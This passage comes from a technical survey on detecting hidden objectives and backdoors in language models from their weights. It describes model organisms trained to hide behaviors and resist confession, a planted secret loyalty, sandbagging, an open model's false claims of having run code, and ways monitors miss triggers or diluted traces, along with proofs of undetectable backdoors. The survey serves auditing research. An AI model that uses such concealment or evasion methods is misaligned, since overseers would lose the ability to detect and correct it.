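The table lists 12 training models for April 2024, but NIST describes only two. The organizers may have made more than they released. The 24 models in the table took up 305 gigabytes, more than twice as much as all 1,200 image classifiers from June 2020.

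TrojAI's organizers released fewer training models in later rounds partly because of cost, but also to encourage detectors that could work with little data. They trained many of the early image classifiers from scratch, but because of the cost of computing, they made every large language model in the program by fine-tuning an existing one.

Six of the 12 test models in the April 2024 round were clean. By the calculation above, a detector that flagged none of those six could still have a false positive rate of up to 39%. A perfect AUC on that round is unlikely to be luck, because a random ranking has only a 1 in 924 chance of putting all six poisoned models above all six clean ones. But an auditor couldn't work out from that AUC how often the detector would flag a clean model.

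### AuditBench and other model organisms

AuditBench is a collection of 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with 14 hidden behaviors among them. Each model plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of the behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversations. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, depend on the situation. One of the 14 is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

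Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behavior by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit it. For half the models, they planted the behavior with 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For the other half, they used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. They then gave each model a second adapter that discouraged confessions. They trained some of these adapters by supervised fine-tuning on answers rewritten to reveal nothing, and the rest by Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

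Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator various tools and measured how often it identified the behavior. The white-box tools all read or altered activations, and none classified weights. There appears to be no published test of a weight-space classifier on AuditBench.

The collection would make a poor training set for a classifier that only has to separate clean models from bad ones, because all 56 models have a hidden behavior. Only four have the secret loyalty, always to the same principal. Researchers could use ordinary Llama adapters as the clean examples, but the classifier might then score perfectly just by recognizing the PRISM-4 persona or the training against confession, which all 56 models share regardless of their hidden objective.

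A more informative experiment would train a classifier to identify which of the 14 behaviors a model has, using the 28 models made from conversations, and test it on the 28 made from documents. Guessing would be right 7% of the time. A much better score would mean that the weights contain some sign of the behavior that doesn't depend on how it was planted, though that sign might only reflect the behavior's topic. Dividing the models at random would make the task too easy, because two models that differ only in how they were trained not to confess probably contain the same first adapter, and one could end up in the training set and the other in the test set.

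Other collections use smaller models, and Wang and colleagues re-examined two of them. The Pando collection hides rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, in a two-billion-parameter model. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in a one-billion-parameter model, using up to seven training recipes for each. This second collection is especially useful for a weight-space classifier because it varies the recipe while keeping the behavior the same.

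### Learning the procedure instead of the objective

The main objection to training on model organisms is that the procedure used to plant an objective leaves its own traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of fine-tuned models with those of the originals. Wang and colleagues apply this method by averaging the difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 web passages unrelated to the fine-tuning, then translating the result into words. For a model trained on documents about cakes, the words might be about baking. This trace comes from the narrow training rather than from an active objective, so a frontier model that acquired an objective during long and varied training might not have it.

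Planting a behavior can also damage a model. The original Pando models scored 86% as high as their base model on a conversation test and 47% as high on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Both scores improved significantly when Wang and colleagues retrained the models with DPO, the preference-based method that Paul also used. In the second collection, two models each showed the same quirk 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally and the other kept repeating itself.

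If the bad examples are damaged and the clean ones aren't, a classifier can succeed by detecting damage. Such a classifier would be of little use against a competent attacker, who would want a disloyal model to seem normal in every other way.

The recipe also affects how well auditing tools work. In AuditBench, averaged over all tools, the investigator identified the behavior in 51% of attempts on document-trained models with supervised training against confession, but in 22% on conversation-trained models with KTO. Both groups had the same 14 planted behaviors. Compared with conversation alone, white-box tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40% to 47% on the first group but lowered it by about four percentage points on the second.

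More realistic organisms aren't necessarily harder to read. Wang and colleagues tested the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, on 19 models from the second collection. It worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76), perhaps because damage to the others obscured the signal. It's unknown whether a weight-space classifier would also work better on less damaged models, since it might have been using the damage as a cue.

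Both Paul's classifier and PEFTGuard gave misleading rankings on adapters made by an unfamiliar method, which is the most direct evidence for the objection in the case of weight-space classifiers. A perfect score on organisms all made the same way is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned to recognize the objective.

### Better organisms and controls

One remedy is to plant each objective in many ways, so that no single procedure predicts the label. Ten objectives, seven recipes and five random seeds would give 350 models with hidden objectives, and a clean counterpart for each would bring the total to 700. By the earlier estimate, fine-tuning them all would still take a tiny fraction of the computing power used for one frontier training run. But variety doesn't guarantee better detection. Pitzalis and colleagues' detector did slightly worse on one unseen attack when they gave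 it a more varied training set.

The clean counterparts matter at least as much as the variety. Each should get the same kind and amount of training, on the same topics, as the model with the hidden objective. If that model was trained to favor a certain company, its counterpart could learn from the same customer questions, with answers that recommend whichever product is best. A classifier that tells the two apart can't be relying on the subject matter or the training method.

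*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) provides some of what is needed, though it aims to predict misalignment from training data rather than from weights. Its 32 datasets include ten designed to cause particular failures and six harmless ones on subjects like astronomy and law. The harmless sets control for the general effects of fine-tuning, but not for the topics of the harmful sets. The other 16 datasets mix bad examples into real instruction-following data in controlled proportions. These come closer to how someone might poison a frontier model, and the same data without the bad examples would make a good control.

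Making an organism behave more naturally doesn't always make its weights more realistic. Wang and colleagues recommend merging a fine-tuned model back toward its base:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Here W₀ is the base model, W₁ is the fine-tuned one, and q is between 0 and 1. A suitable q keeps much of the planted behavior while undoing some of the damage. But merging only multiplies the weight difference by q. If q is 0.5, singular values of 3.16 and 0 become 1.58 and 0, so the largest still accounts for the whole sum. Concentration, entropy, stable rank and effective rank don't change. Huster and colleagues' classifier divides each weight difference by its spread, which cancels q. Merging would therefore hide almost nothing from these classifiers, and researchers would need to change the training itself to remove the marks.

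Whatever the training set, the classifier should be tested on recipes it has never seen. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) went further and trained a detector only on harmless defects in about 4,400 networks. It caught 94% of one type of backdoor but also flagged 20% of clean networks. Each network had only about 2,000 parameters.

### From planted to natural objectives

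Passing all these tests would only show that a classifier can find objectives that people planted. There seems to be no published evidence on whether a weight-space classifier trained on model organisms can detect a hidden objective that arose on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a bad behavior emerges more diffusely.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives two reasons why natural misalignment is hard to study: researchers often don't know whether a model is misaligned, and they can't easily control the other ways in which models differ. The paper therefore uses model organisms, some of which are closer to natural misalignment than most model organisms are. One is trained only on conversations in which the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. If it then also confirms wrong answers, it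 has become sycophantic without being trained on any examples of sycophancy. A classifier trained on models that were taught sycophancy directly could be tested on models like this one, which would at least show whether it can detect the same objective when it arises in a different way.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training leaves detectable traces in the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Watch the Weights* that the strongest singular vectors of a weight difference often correspond to newly learned behaviors. They applied their method to three widely used open models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to look for peculiarities each had acquired in fine-tuning. This is encouraging because nobody made those models for a detection experiment. But a peculiarity isn't necessarily a hidden objective, and the models had no labels showing whether any peculiarity was one.

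Even a small number of confirmed natural cases would be valuable. A detector that caught only half of such cases would catch five out of five about 3% of the time, so five independent successes would show with 95% confidence that its true rate is higher than half. Finding even five would be difficult, because each needs available weights and an objective that researchers have confirmed by other means. The sample would also be biased, because researchers would have found these cases with behavioral tests or other existing methods, while an auditor would want the classifier mainly for the objectives that those methods miss.

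## How can one unique model be judged without comparable models?

A frontier model has no population of similar models because its developer carried out the full training run only once. The classifiers described so far learn from many comparable models, so an auditor would need some substitute. Researchers have tried the model's earlier versions, its ordinary conversations and large numbers of fine-tuned copies. Most of these can do little or nothing to reveal an objective that the model acquired before the earliest version the auditor trusts.

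### Why other models' scores don't transfer

Huster and colleagues' linear classifier keeps 1,000 particular weights and learns a coefficient for each. If one of them is in column 4,500 of a matrix, a model whose matrices have only 4,096 columns has no such weight. A model with the same dimensions does have one, but if the two models started from different random weights, their neurons are ordered differently, so the weight probably has an unrelated role.

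Spectral features avoid both problems, since anyone can compute the stable rank of any matrix. But the auditor still needs to know which values are normal. Suppose a frontier model gets a suspicion score of 7. That would be alarming if clean models of its kind scored between 1 and 3, but unremarkable if they scored between 4 and 12. The auditor can't tell which range applies from the model's own score, so one model isn't enough to calibrate a threshold.

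A few clean models for comparison would help only a little. Suppose the auditor has n of them and flags the new model if it scores higher than all of them. If the new model is also clean and nothing else sets it apart, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score. The false positive rate is therefore

1 / (n + 1)

With five clean models for comparison, the false alarm rate is 17%, and lowering it to 1% takes 99 clean models. These figures are optimistic, because a new frontier model usually differs from older ones in size, data and training methods, and any of these differences could raise its score.

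The auditor could compare the model's layers with each other instead. This might reveal a backdoor that changed only a few layers, but not an objective that changed all of them about equally. Layers also differ for ordinary reasons, such as their depth.

### Earlier checkpoints and other relatives

Developers normally save checkpoints during training. The final weights are the starting weights plus the changes made in each stage:

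W = W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔWₘ

If the auditor trusts the checkpoint saved after stage c and subtracts it, only the changes from later stages remain. If the model acquired an objective in stage c or earlier and later training did not change it, the objective cancels out.

Using an earlier checkpoint reduces this risk but makes the difference harder to interpret. Only the random initial weights are certain to contain no learned objective, and subtracting them leaves everything the model has learned. An objective that made up 1% of the change in a short final stage might make up a tiny fraction of a percent of the change over the whole run.

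Other relatives have similar blind spots.

| Substitute | What a comparison could isolate | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Changes since that checkpoint | Any objective the model already had by then |
| Base model before post-training | Changes made in post-training | An objective from pretraining, for example from poisoned web pages |
| Sibling fine-tunes of the same base | What is unusual about this fine-tune | Anything in the shared base or in data that all the siblings share |
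| Smaller models from the same recipe | Effects that someone added outside the recipe | An objective that the recipe itself produces, or one that appears only in larger models |

Comparing a model with its earlier checkpoints also violates the assumption that nothing else sets the examined model apart. If a statistic rises steadily during ordinary training, the final model will have the highest value and the rule above will always flag it. Smaller models have matrices of different sizes, so the auditor can't subtract their weights from the examined model's and would have to extrapolate normal values from small models to large ones. This seems risky, since in Lelle's results the best statistic for a small Qwen model barely worked on a larger one.

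An experiment by Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, illustrates how much judging a model depends on having a sibling to compare it with. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text and told it that one was poisoned. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword. Astra could read the files but couldn't run code.

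Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten attempts when the two models came from separate training runs, one with poison mixed in throughout. When the poisoned model was the clean one plus some extra training, Astra succeeded in seven of ten attempts, and guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. The second pair is more closely related and would give a program a much cleaner ΔW to analyze, but Astra had to compare the raw numbers by reading them, and the differences were small and spread over all the weights.

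Even the perfect result probably depended on a side effect. Astra noticed that a few rare tokens had trained embeddings in the poisoned model and untrained ones in the clean model, and mistook them for the trigger. Goworek and colleagues think these traces came from the gibberish, which used the whole vocabulary. A loyalty expressed in ordinary words might leave no such traces. Astra never found the real trigger. It also always had a related model to compare with and knew that one of the two was bad, and an auditor with a single frontier model would have neither advantage.

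### Other behaviors as controls

If no comparable model exists, an auditor may still be able to compare different behaviors of the same model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model should need less training to show a behavior openly if it already has a hidden tendency toward it. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the suspected behavior while updating only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. Then they compute

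R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) measures how strongly the model shows the behavior after this restricted training, and e(1) is the same measure when all the trainable parameters can change. A high R at a small p suggests that the tendency was already there.

They tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that led to this behavior, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trainable, R was 0.64 for the false claims about running code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviors. The result is especially relevant to hidden objectives because nobody is known to have planted the false claims.

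Some behaviors are harder to learn than others, which weakens this approach. In another test, Kane and colleagues planted five behaviors in separate copies of a smaller model. All five copies struggled to learn laziness under the restriction, even the one that already had it as a hidden behavior. So a model with a low R may still have the tendency, and a high R may only mean that the behavior is easy to learn. The auditor also has to guess the behavior, though not what triggers it. A rough guess can be enough. On seven AuditBench models, examples related to the hidden behavior were enough to separate each model from its original. But this test trains and runs the model rather than reading its weights.

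### Monitoring along directions from the weights

*Watch the Weights* avoids the need for other models by judging a model's inputs instead of the model itself. Its method, WeightWatch, starts from the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, and splits each matrix of changes into separate directions:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to inputs along a direction v and changes the output along a direction u, with a strength given by the singular value σ. The ΔW with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1) from the introduction has only one term, which responds to inputs along (1, 1) and always changes the output along (2, 1). WeightWatch takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model.

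WeightWatch uses the weights to choose which directions to monitor, but its evidence comes from the activations produced when the model runs. As the model processes ordinary conversations, WeightWatch measures how closely the activations point along each direction and records the highest and lowest values. It flags any conversation with a value outside this range, then widens the range to include that value.

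The false positive rate follows from the same reasoning as the rule for comparing models. The nth ordinary conversation has a 1/n chance of setting a new high along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about

2t / n

With 1,280 directions and a million conversations, this is 0.26%. An auditor can collect that many conversations from one model but could never collect that many comparable models.

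The table gives results from the latest version of the paper for models that drop their safety restrictions when they see a trigger.

| How the backdoor was planted | Types of trigger | Triggered completions flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5 | 100% for four, 67% for one | 0.20–0.42% |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 1 | 99.8% | 0.70% |

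Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Ordinary conversations also contain these words, so the normal range already covered much of their effect. Detection was much better with different trigger words. A secret loyalty that influenced many ordinary conversations could also go undetected, because its effects would become part of the monitor's normal range.

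WeightWatch was less consistent on changes that involve a whole subject rather than a trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan tested three models that other researchers had trained to forget material such as the Harry Potter books or hazardous biology knowledge. WeightWatch flagged 91% and 95% of completions about the forgotten material in two of the models, but only 36% in the third.

The researchers also ran a million conversations through the publicly released OLMo, Qwen and Llama models. A language model summarized the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction. Qwen had 26 directions involving emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama had two. When given 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Only Qwen had directions for political content, mostly Chinese political essays. All three models had directions for writing prompts for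 the image generator Midjourney.

But WeightWatch found no direction in OLMo that matched politics, even though between 2% and 4% of the model's sampled fine-tuning data was political. It also can't find a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the conversations. When the researchers used the singular vectors of the final weights, without the base model, detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others.

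### Diluting the traces of fine-tuning

Other methods compare the activations of a fine-tuned model and its base model on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this on 33 model organisms. An AI agent that had the activation differences and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad training objective for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no activation differences identified it for 39%.

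The agent did about as well with an older reference, the base model from before chat training, when tested on five false facts planted in each of two chat models. This suggests that an auditor could compare a model with an earlier checkpoint and still detect a late, narrow change. But the comparison worked because the narrow training left much stronger traces than the chat training did. When the researchers looked for traces of broad chat training, they found few or none, which supports the worry that an objective formed during varied training would be hard to detect.

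Mixing in ordinary data weakens even the narrow traces. The researchers kept 40,000 training documents about a false fact and added varying amounts of general web text. Adding only 4,000 passages made the traces significantly weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never rose above the level for identifying only the topic. But dilution can also hinder an attacker, because one of the three models learned the false fact much less well from the mixed data.

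*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) found that diluted fine-tuning still leaves information in a model's outputs. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary before choosing each one it writes. Diff Mining runs the fine-tuned model and its base on the same 1,000 passages, and at each of the first 30 positions it lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most. It then counts how often each token appears in these 30,000 lists. If the lists were random and the vocabulary had 128,000 tokens, each token would appear about 23 times. A token that fine-tuning pushed into 5% of the lists would appear 1,500 times, even if the model never wrote it.

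Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every level of dilution, up to two parts ordinary data to one part fine-tuning data. Kocher and colleagues also tried Diff Mining on a model with 52 planted biases, all based on false beliefs about which responses score higher with the reward models used in training. The top tokens included words related to at least a third of the biases, such as "chocolate" for the belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. But Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a known list of biases. An auditor without that list might not be able to infer the bias from "chocolate", let alone from "Tech", which the researchers matched to a bias about technological progress.

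### Training a model to describe its own changes

A developer can also create comparable models by fine-tuning many copies of the model it wants to examine. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) use such copies to train a model to describe how its own weights have changed, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning.

For their main test, they made 4,760 rank-1 adapters for a base model. Each made the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message began with a code containing the right three digits. They set aside 100 of these adapters for testing and used the other 4,660 to train one further adapter, A. They attached A to one fine-tuned copy at a time, asked "What topic were you trained on?" and adjusted A to make the correct answer more likely. This means minimizing

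L = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | q, W₀ + ΔWᵢ + A)

where q is the question, yᵢ is the correct topic for copy i, and the weights after the comma are the ones the model uses to answer. The model doesn't receive ΔWᵢ as a list of numbers to read. It runs with those changes in place, so this method, too, requires running the model.

On Qwen3-4B, the answers for the 100 unseen copies scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 without A. The adapter also worked for a kind of trigger absent from its training data, an invisible character at a random position in the message, scoring 4.58. It did well on copies of a Gemma model whose weights had all changed in fine-tuning, but clearly worse on such copies of Qwen3-4B.

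When Goel and colleagues trained the adapter to name the trigger code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. They suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder, just as it can be easy to see that a program can print "yes" but hard to find the password that makes it do so. Adapters also didn't generalize to other kinds of change. One trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on models that had learned a news story, and one trained on news stories scored 1.22 on hidden topics.

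In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) addressed the second failure with a larger base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and about 600 fine-tuned copies with many kinds of behavior. They tested the resulting adapter on the AuditBench models of Sheshadri and colleagues. An AI investigator identified the hidden behavior 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

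The adapter also describes behaviors that the examined model doesn't have, often ones from the adapter's training set. For example, it reported some form of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in 33% of responses from two models that did sandbag, but also in 16% of responses from AuditBench models that did not.

Shenoy and colleagues ran a rare direct test of whether an adapter can detect a hidden behavior that was already in the reference model. They made fine-tuned copies of an AuditBench model and trained an adapter to report only the newly added behaviors, so the original hidden behavior was present in every copy but never labeled. For two such behaviors, the adapter reported the hidden behavior in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviors were newer than the reference. A classifier that read only ΔW would have had no direct evidence of the older behaviors.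 The adapter probably could still detect them sometimes because it runs the whole model. Still, a report rate of 8–10% would be hard to distinguish from false reports, which were especially common when the researchers applied an adapter to the base model it had started from.

All these behaviors were planted. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, most of them not made for alignment research. They used 1,523 test prompts to measure whether each model had become more or less likely than its base model to help with harmful requests, and trained adapters to describe these shifts. The adapters generalized to new models and new categories of harm. This is closer to detecting an objective that arose by accident, but the adapters were trained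 on labels from behavioral tests, so it is unclear whether they could report an objective that such tests miss.

### Reading weights without a reference

Kabra and colleagues' Weight Oracles can examine a network without running it or comparing it with a trusted earlier version. An oracle is a language model with three billion parameters that receives each row of the network's weight matrices as if it were a word, along with a label for the matrix it came from. It answers questions about the weights, such as whether some neurons are dead or whether one pathway dominates. A program combines the answers to 13 such questions into a single suspicion score.

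The training networks included clean ones and ones with harmless defects, such as a matrix scaled up by up to 80% or rows of weights set to zero. None had a backdoor, but one defect made a network favor a particular answer whenever a particular token appeared. So the oracle can detect backdoors without training on them, as claimed, but it was trained on a similar defect.

The oracle's AUC was 0.93 on backdoors with a trigger at the start of the input and 0.81 on a mixture of four types. Kabra and colleagues also compared the oracle with a hand-designed statistic based on the attention weights.

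| Type of backdoor in the mixture | Oracle | Attention statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Trained to keep common weight statistics normal | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Trigger at the start, planted much more weakly | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trigger at the end | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The statistic did slightly better than the oracle on the attack it suited best, but no better than guessing on the last two. The oracle stayed useful on all four, which matters more to an auditor who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect.

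This approach doesn't need backdoored training examples, but it still needs comparable models. The oracle learned what is normal from thousands of networks that shared one architecture and had about 2,000 parameters each. Scaling up would be difficult because the oracle has to process every row of every matrix. Kabra and colleagues expect this to become impractical beyond a few million parameters unless the weights can be compressed without losing the evidence of a backdoor.

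The error rates are also too high for screening. Suppose a detector with the oracle's true positive rate of 94% and false positive rate of 20% examined 10,000 models, of which 1%, or 100, were bad. It would flag 94 of the bad models and 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones, so the probability that a flagged model was bad would be

94 / (94 + 1,980) ≈ 4.5%

The same calculation applies to a single frontier model if the auditor initially thinks there is a 1% chance that it is bad. A flag would raise that to 4.5%, and a clean result would lower it to about 0.08%. But this assumes that the error rates hold for the frontier model, and nobody has measured them on anything like it.

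A flagged model would be more likely bad than not only if the classifier's false positive rate were below about 0.95%. By the rule of three, showing this would require testing the classifier on more than 300 clean models without flagging any. Fine-tuned copies of the examined model couldn't count as clean, because they would inherit any hidden objective it already had.

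## Are there limits in principle to detection from weights?

Cryptographers have proved that someone who controls the training of certain networks can plant backdoors that no efficient test of the weights will find, however many labeled examples the test learns from. The proofs don't cover networks trained the way frontier models are. They are also about backdoors deliberately designed to be undetectable, so they provide little evidence about objectives that arise in ordinary training.

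### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier works well, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish such classifiers from honestly trained ones. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

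Access to the weights affects what a test can find. Goldwasser and colleagues proved results for black-box testers, who see only outputs, and for white-box testers, who also see every weight and the training data. Each result assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain mathematical problem.

| Models covered | What the tester can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions exist |
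| Random Fourier feature networks, with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU networks, with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | The planted clique problem is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, and the planted clique problem involves finding a group of points that someone has secretly linked together in a random network. Much of modern cryptography depends on the assumptions that one-way functions exist and that the lattice problems are hard to solve.

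The black-box result is very general, but it doesn't limit a classifier that reads weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that anyone who inspects the weights can easily discover the planted mechanism. The result supports reading weights, because it shows that behavioral tests alone can't rule out a backdoor. Finding an input that activates the backdoor remains infeasible even with the weights. Eggen and colleagues describe similar work by Draguns and colleagues on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. No efficient search can find the triggers of those backdoors, but the weights don't fully hide that a backdoor is there.

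The white-box results do limit weight-space classifiers. They cover networks in which the hidden layer consists of fixed random numbers and training adjusts only the output layer. The planter can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. No efficient test can detect the tampering, even if the planter later reveals those numbers.

### What this means for AUC

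Cryptographers measure a test by its distinguishing advantage. For a classifier that flags every model above some threshold, this is the gap between its true and false positive rates:

|TPR − FPR| ≤ δ

White-box undetectability means that δ is negligible for every efficient test. As the problem size n grows, δ eventually becomes smaller than 1/nᵏ for any fixed k > 0.

The same limit applies to the AUC. Suppose an auditor trains one clean model, scores both it and the examined model, and flags the examined model if its score is higher. If the examined model is clean, this happens half the time. If it is backdoored, the probability is the AUC, by definition. The whole procedure is itself an efficient test, so

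|AUC − 0.5| ≤ δ

If δ were 0.01, the AUC would be between 0.49 and 0.51. A classifier that flagged 20% of clean models could catch at most 21% of backdoored ones. If an auditor initially thought a model had a 1% chance of being backdoored, a flag would raise that to only about 1.05%, compared with 4.5% at the Weight Oracle's error rates. The classifier also couldn't have an AUC far below 0.5, as PEFTGuard did on AdaLoRA adapters.

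More labeled examples wouldn't help, even if a researcher who knew the planting method made thousands of clean and backdoored networks, each with a new key, and trained a classifier on them. Making the networks, training the classifier and running it would together be one efficient procedure, so the theorem covers it. This obstacle is more fundamental than the failures on unseen attacks, which examples of the right attack could usually fix.

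The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, so it doesn't give a value of δ for any particular network. Eggen and colleagues also point out that for random ReLU networks, the best possible advantage shrinks toward zero, but too slowly to count as negligible.

### Extensions to deeper networks

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that some backdoors can't be detected even by a tester with unlimited computing power. The result covers networks with many layers, but the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input into fewer numbers. The later layers can be trained, as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, which is very different from giving the network a secret loyalty.

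No test can have an advantage greater than the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored networks, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Bogdanov and colleagues' bound on this distance is

√(m/n)

This bound is 0.01 if the first layer compresses its input 10,000-fold. In their demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers, which gives a bound of 0.57, too large to limit a detector much. They left a precise estimate for networks of that size to future work.

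*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to a broader class of models through obfuscation, which means rewriting a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the method is far from practical and that even the honest models in the comparison must contain obfuscated circuits. An auditor who found such a circuit in a frontier model would already have good reason to be suspicious.

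There is no such proof for deep networks trained in the ordinary way. The original white-box theorem requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that a pretrained model's weights have no known distribution. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that detection is also intractable for a backdoor they built in modern image classifiers.

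They also discuss a proof by Choudhary and colleagues for pretrained image classifiers, in which the "clean" model is the original with random noise added to its weights. An auditor with the original weights could therefore see at once that someone had changed them, but not whether the change hid a backdoor.

### Judging an input instead of a model

Because some backdoored models are undetectable, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task. Their defender has to recognize a trigger when the model receives it, rather than judge the model in advance. They define the task as a game:

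1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from some class of functions.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

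The defender sees a complete description of the function. A class of functions is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins with high probability against every attacker, even one who knows it. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could too easily make the backdoor undetectable.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to

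VC × ε

until it reaches one half, which is no better than guessing. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is, so backdoors in more flexible classes have to be rarer for the defender to catch them.

The defender wins by learning how the function normally behaves from its outputs on random inputs, then predicting its output on the suspicious input. If the backdoor affects few inputs, a small enough sample will usually miss it, and the prediction will match the clean function. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if the function's actual output differs from the majority prediction.

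This strategy can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defender exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Defense can also be easier than learning, at least in an idealized model of computation, where some classes have an efficient defender but no efficient learning algorithm.

Decision trees are a natural example of fast defense. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 end points, the inputs are random strings of bits, and the backdoor changes the answer for at most one in 2⁴⁰ of them. The clean and backdoored trees can give different answers this rarely only if they apply at least 40 tests to the trigger in total. But the clean tree applies 20 or more tests to fewer than 0.1% of random inputs, since at most one input in a million reaches each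 end point at that depth. The backdoored tree therefore almost always applies more than 20 tests to the trigger, so the defender only has to count the tests to detect it.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it uses information about how the function reaches its answer. It resembles reading weights more than the voting strategy does, but it still requires the suspicious input.

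Their main negative result concerns Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates. If one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits isn't efficiently defendable. Even a defender given both the backdoored circuit and its trigger may do hardly better than guessing.

The negative result carries over to weight-space classifiers, but the positive results don't, because these classifiers have no suspicious input to examine. A classifier that could distinguish f from f* without the input could win the game by ignoring the input, so any efficient classifier must have an AUC close to 0.5 on these circuits. Since neural networks can compute any Boolean circuit, no efficient classifier can work on every possible neural network.

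### Worst-case design and ordinary training

These theorems show that some backdoors are undetectable, but they don't show that most are. Near-perfect detection of backdoored LoRA adapters doesn't contradict them, because the people who made those adapters didn't use cryptography to hide the backdoors. But those detection results also can't show how well a classifier would do against an attacker who designs the weights to defeat it.

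An insider at an AI company might be such an attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether white-box undetectable backdoors can survive later training that adjusts all the weights, and nobody has proved that they can. If the insider can only tamper with the random numbers, the company could generate them jointly on several servers, at least one of which the insider has not compromised. This would block the white-box attacks of Goldwasser and colleagues without anyone having to detect a backdoor in the finished weights.

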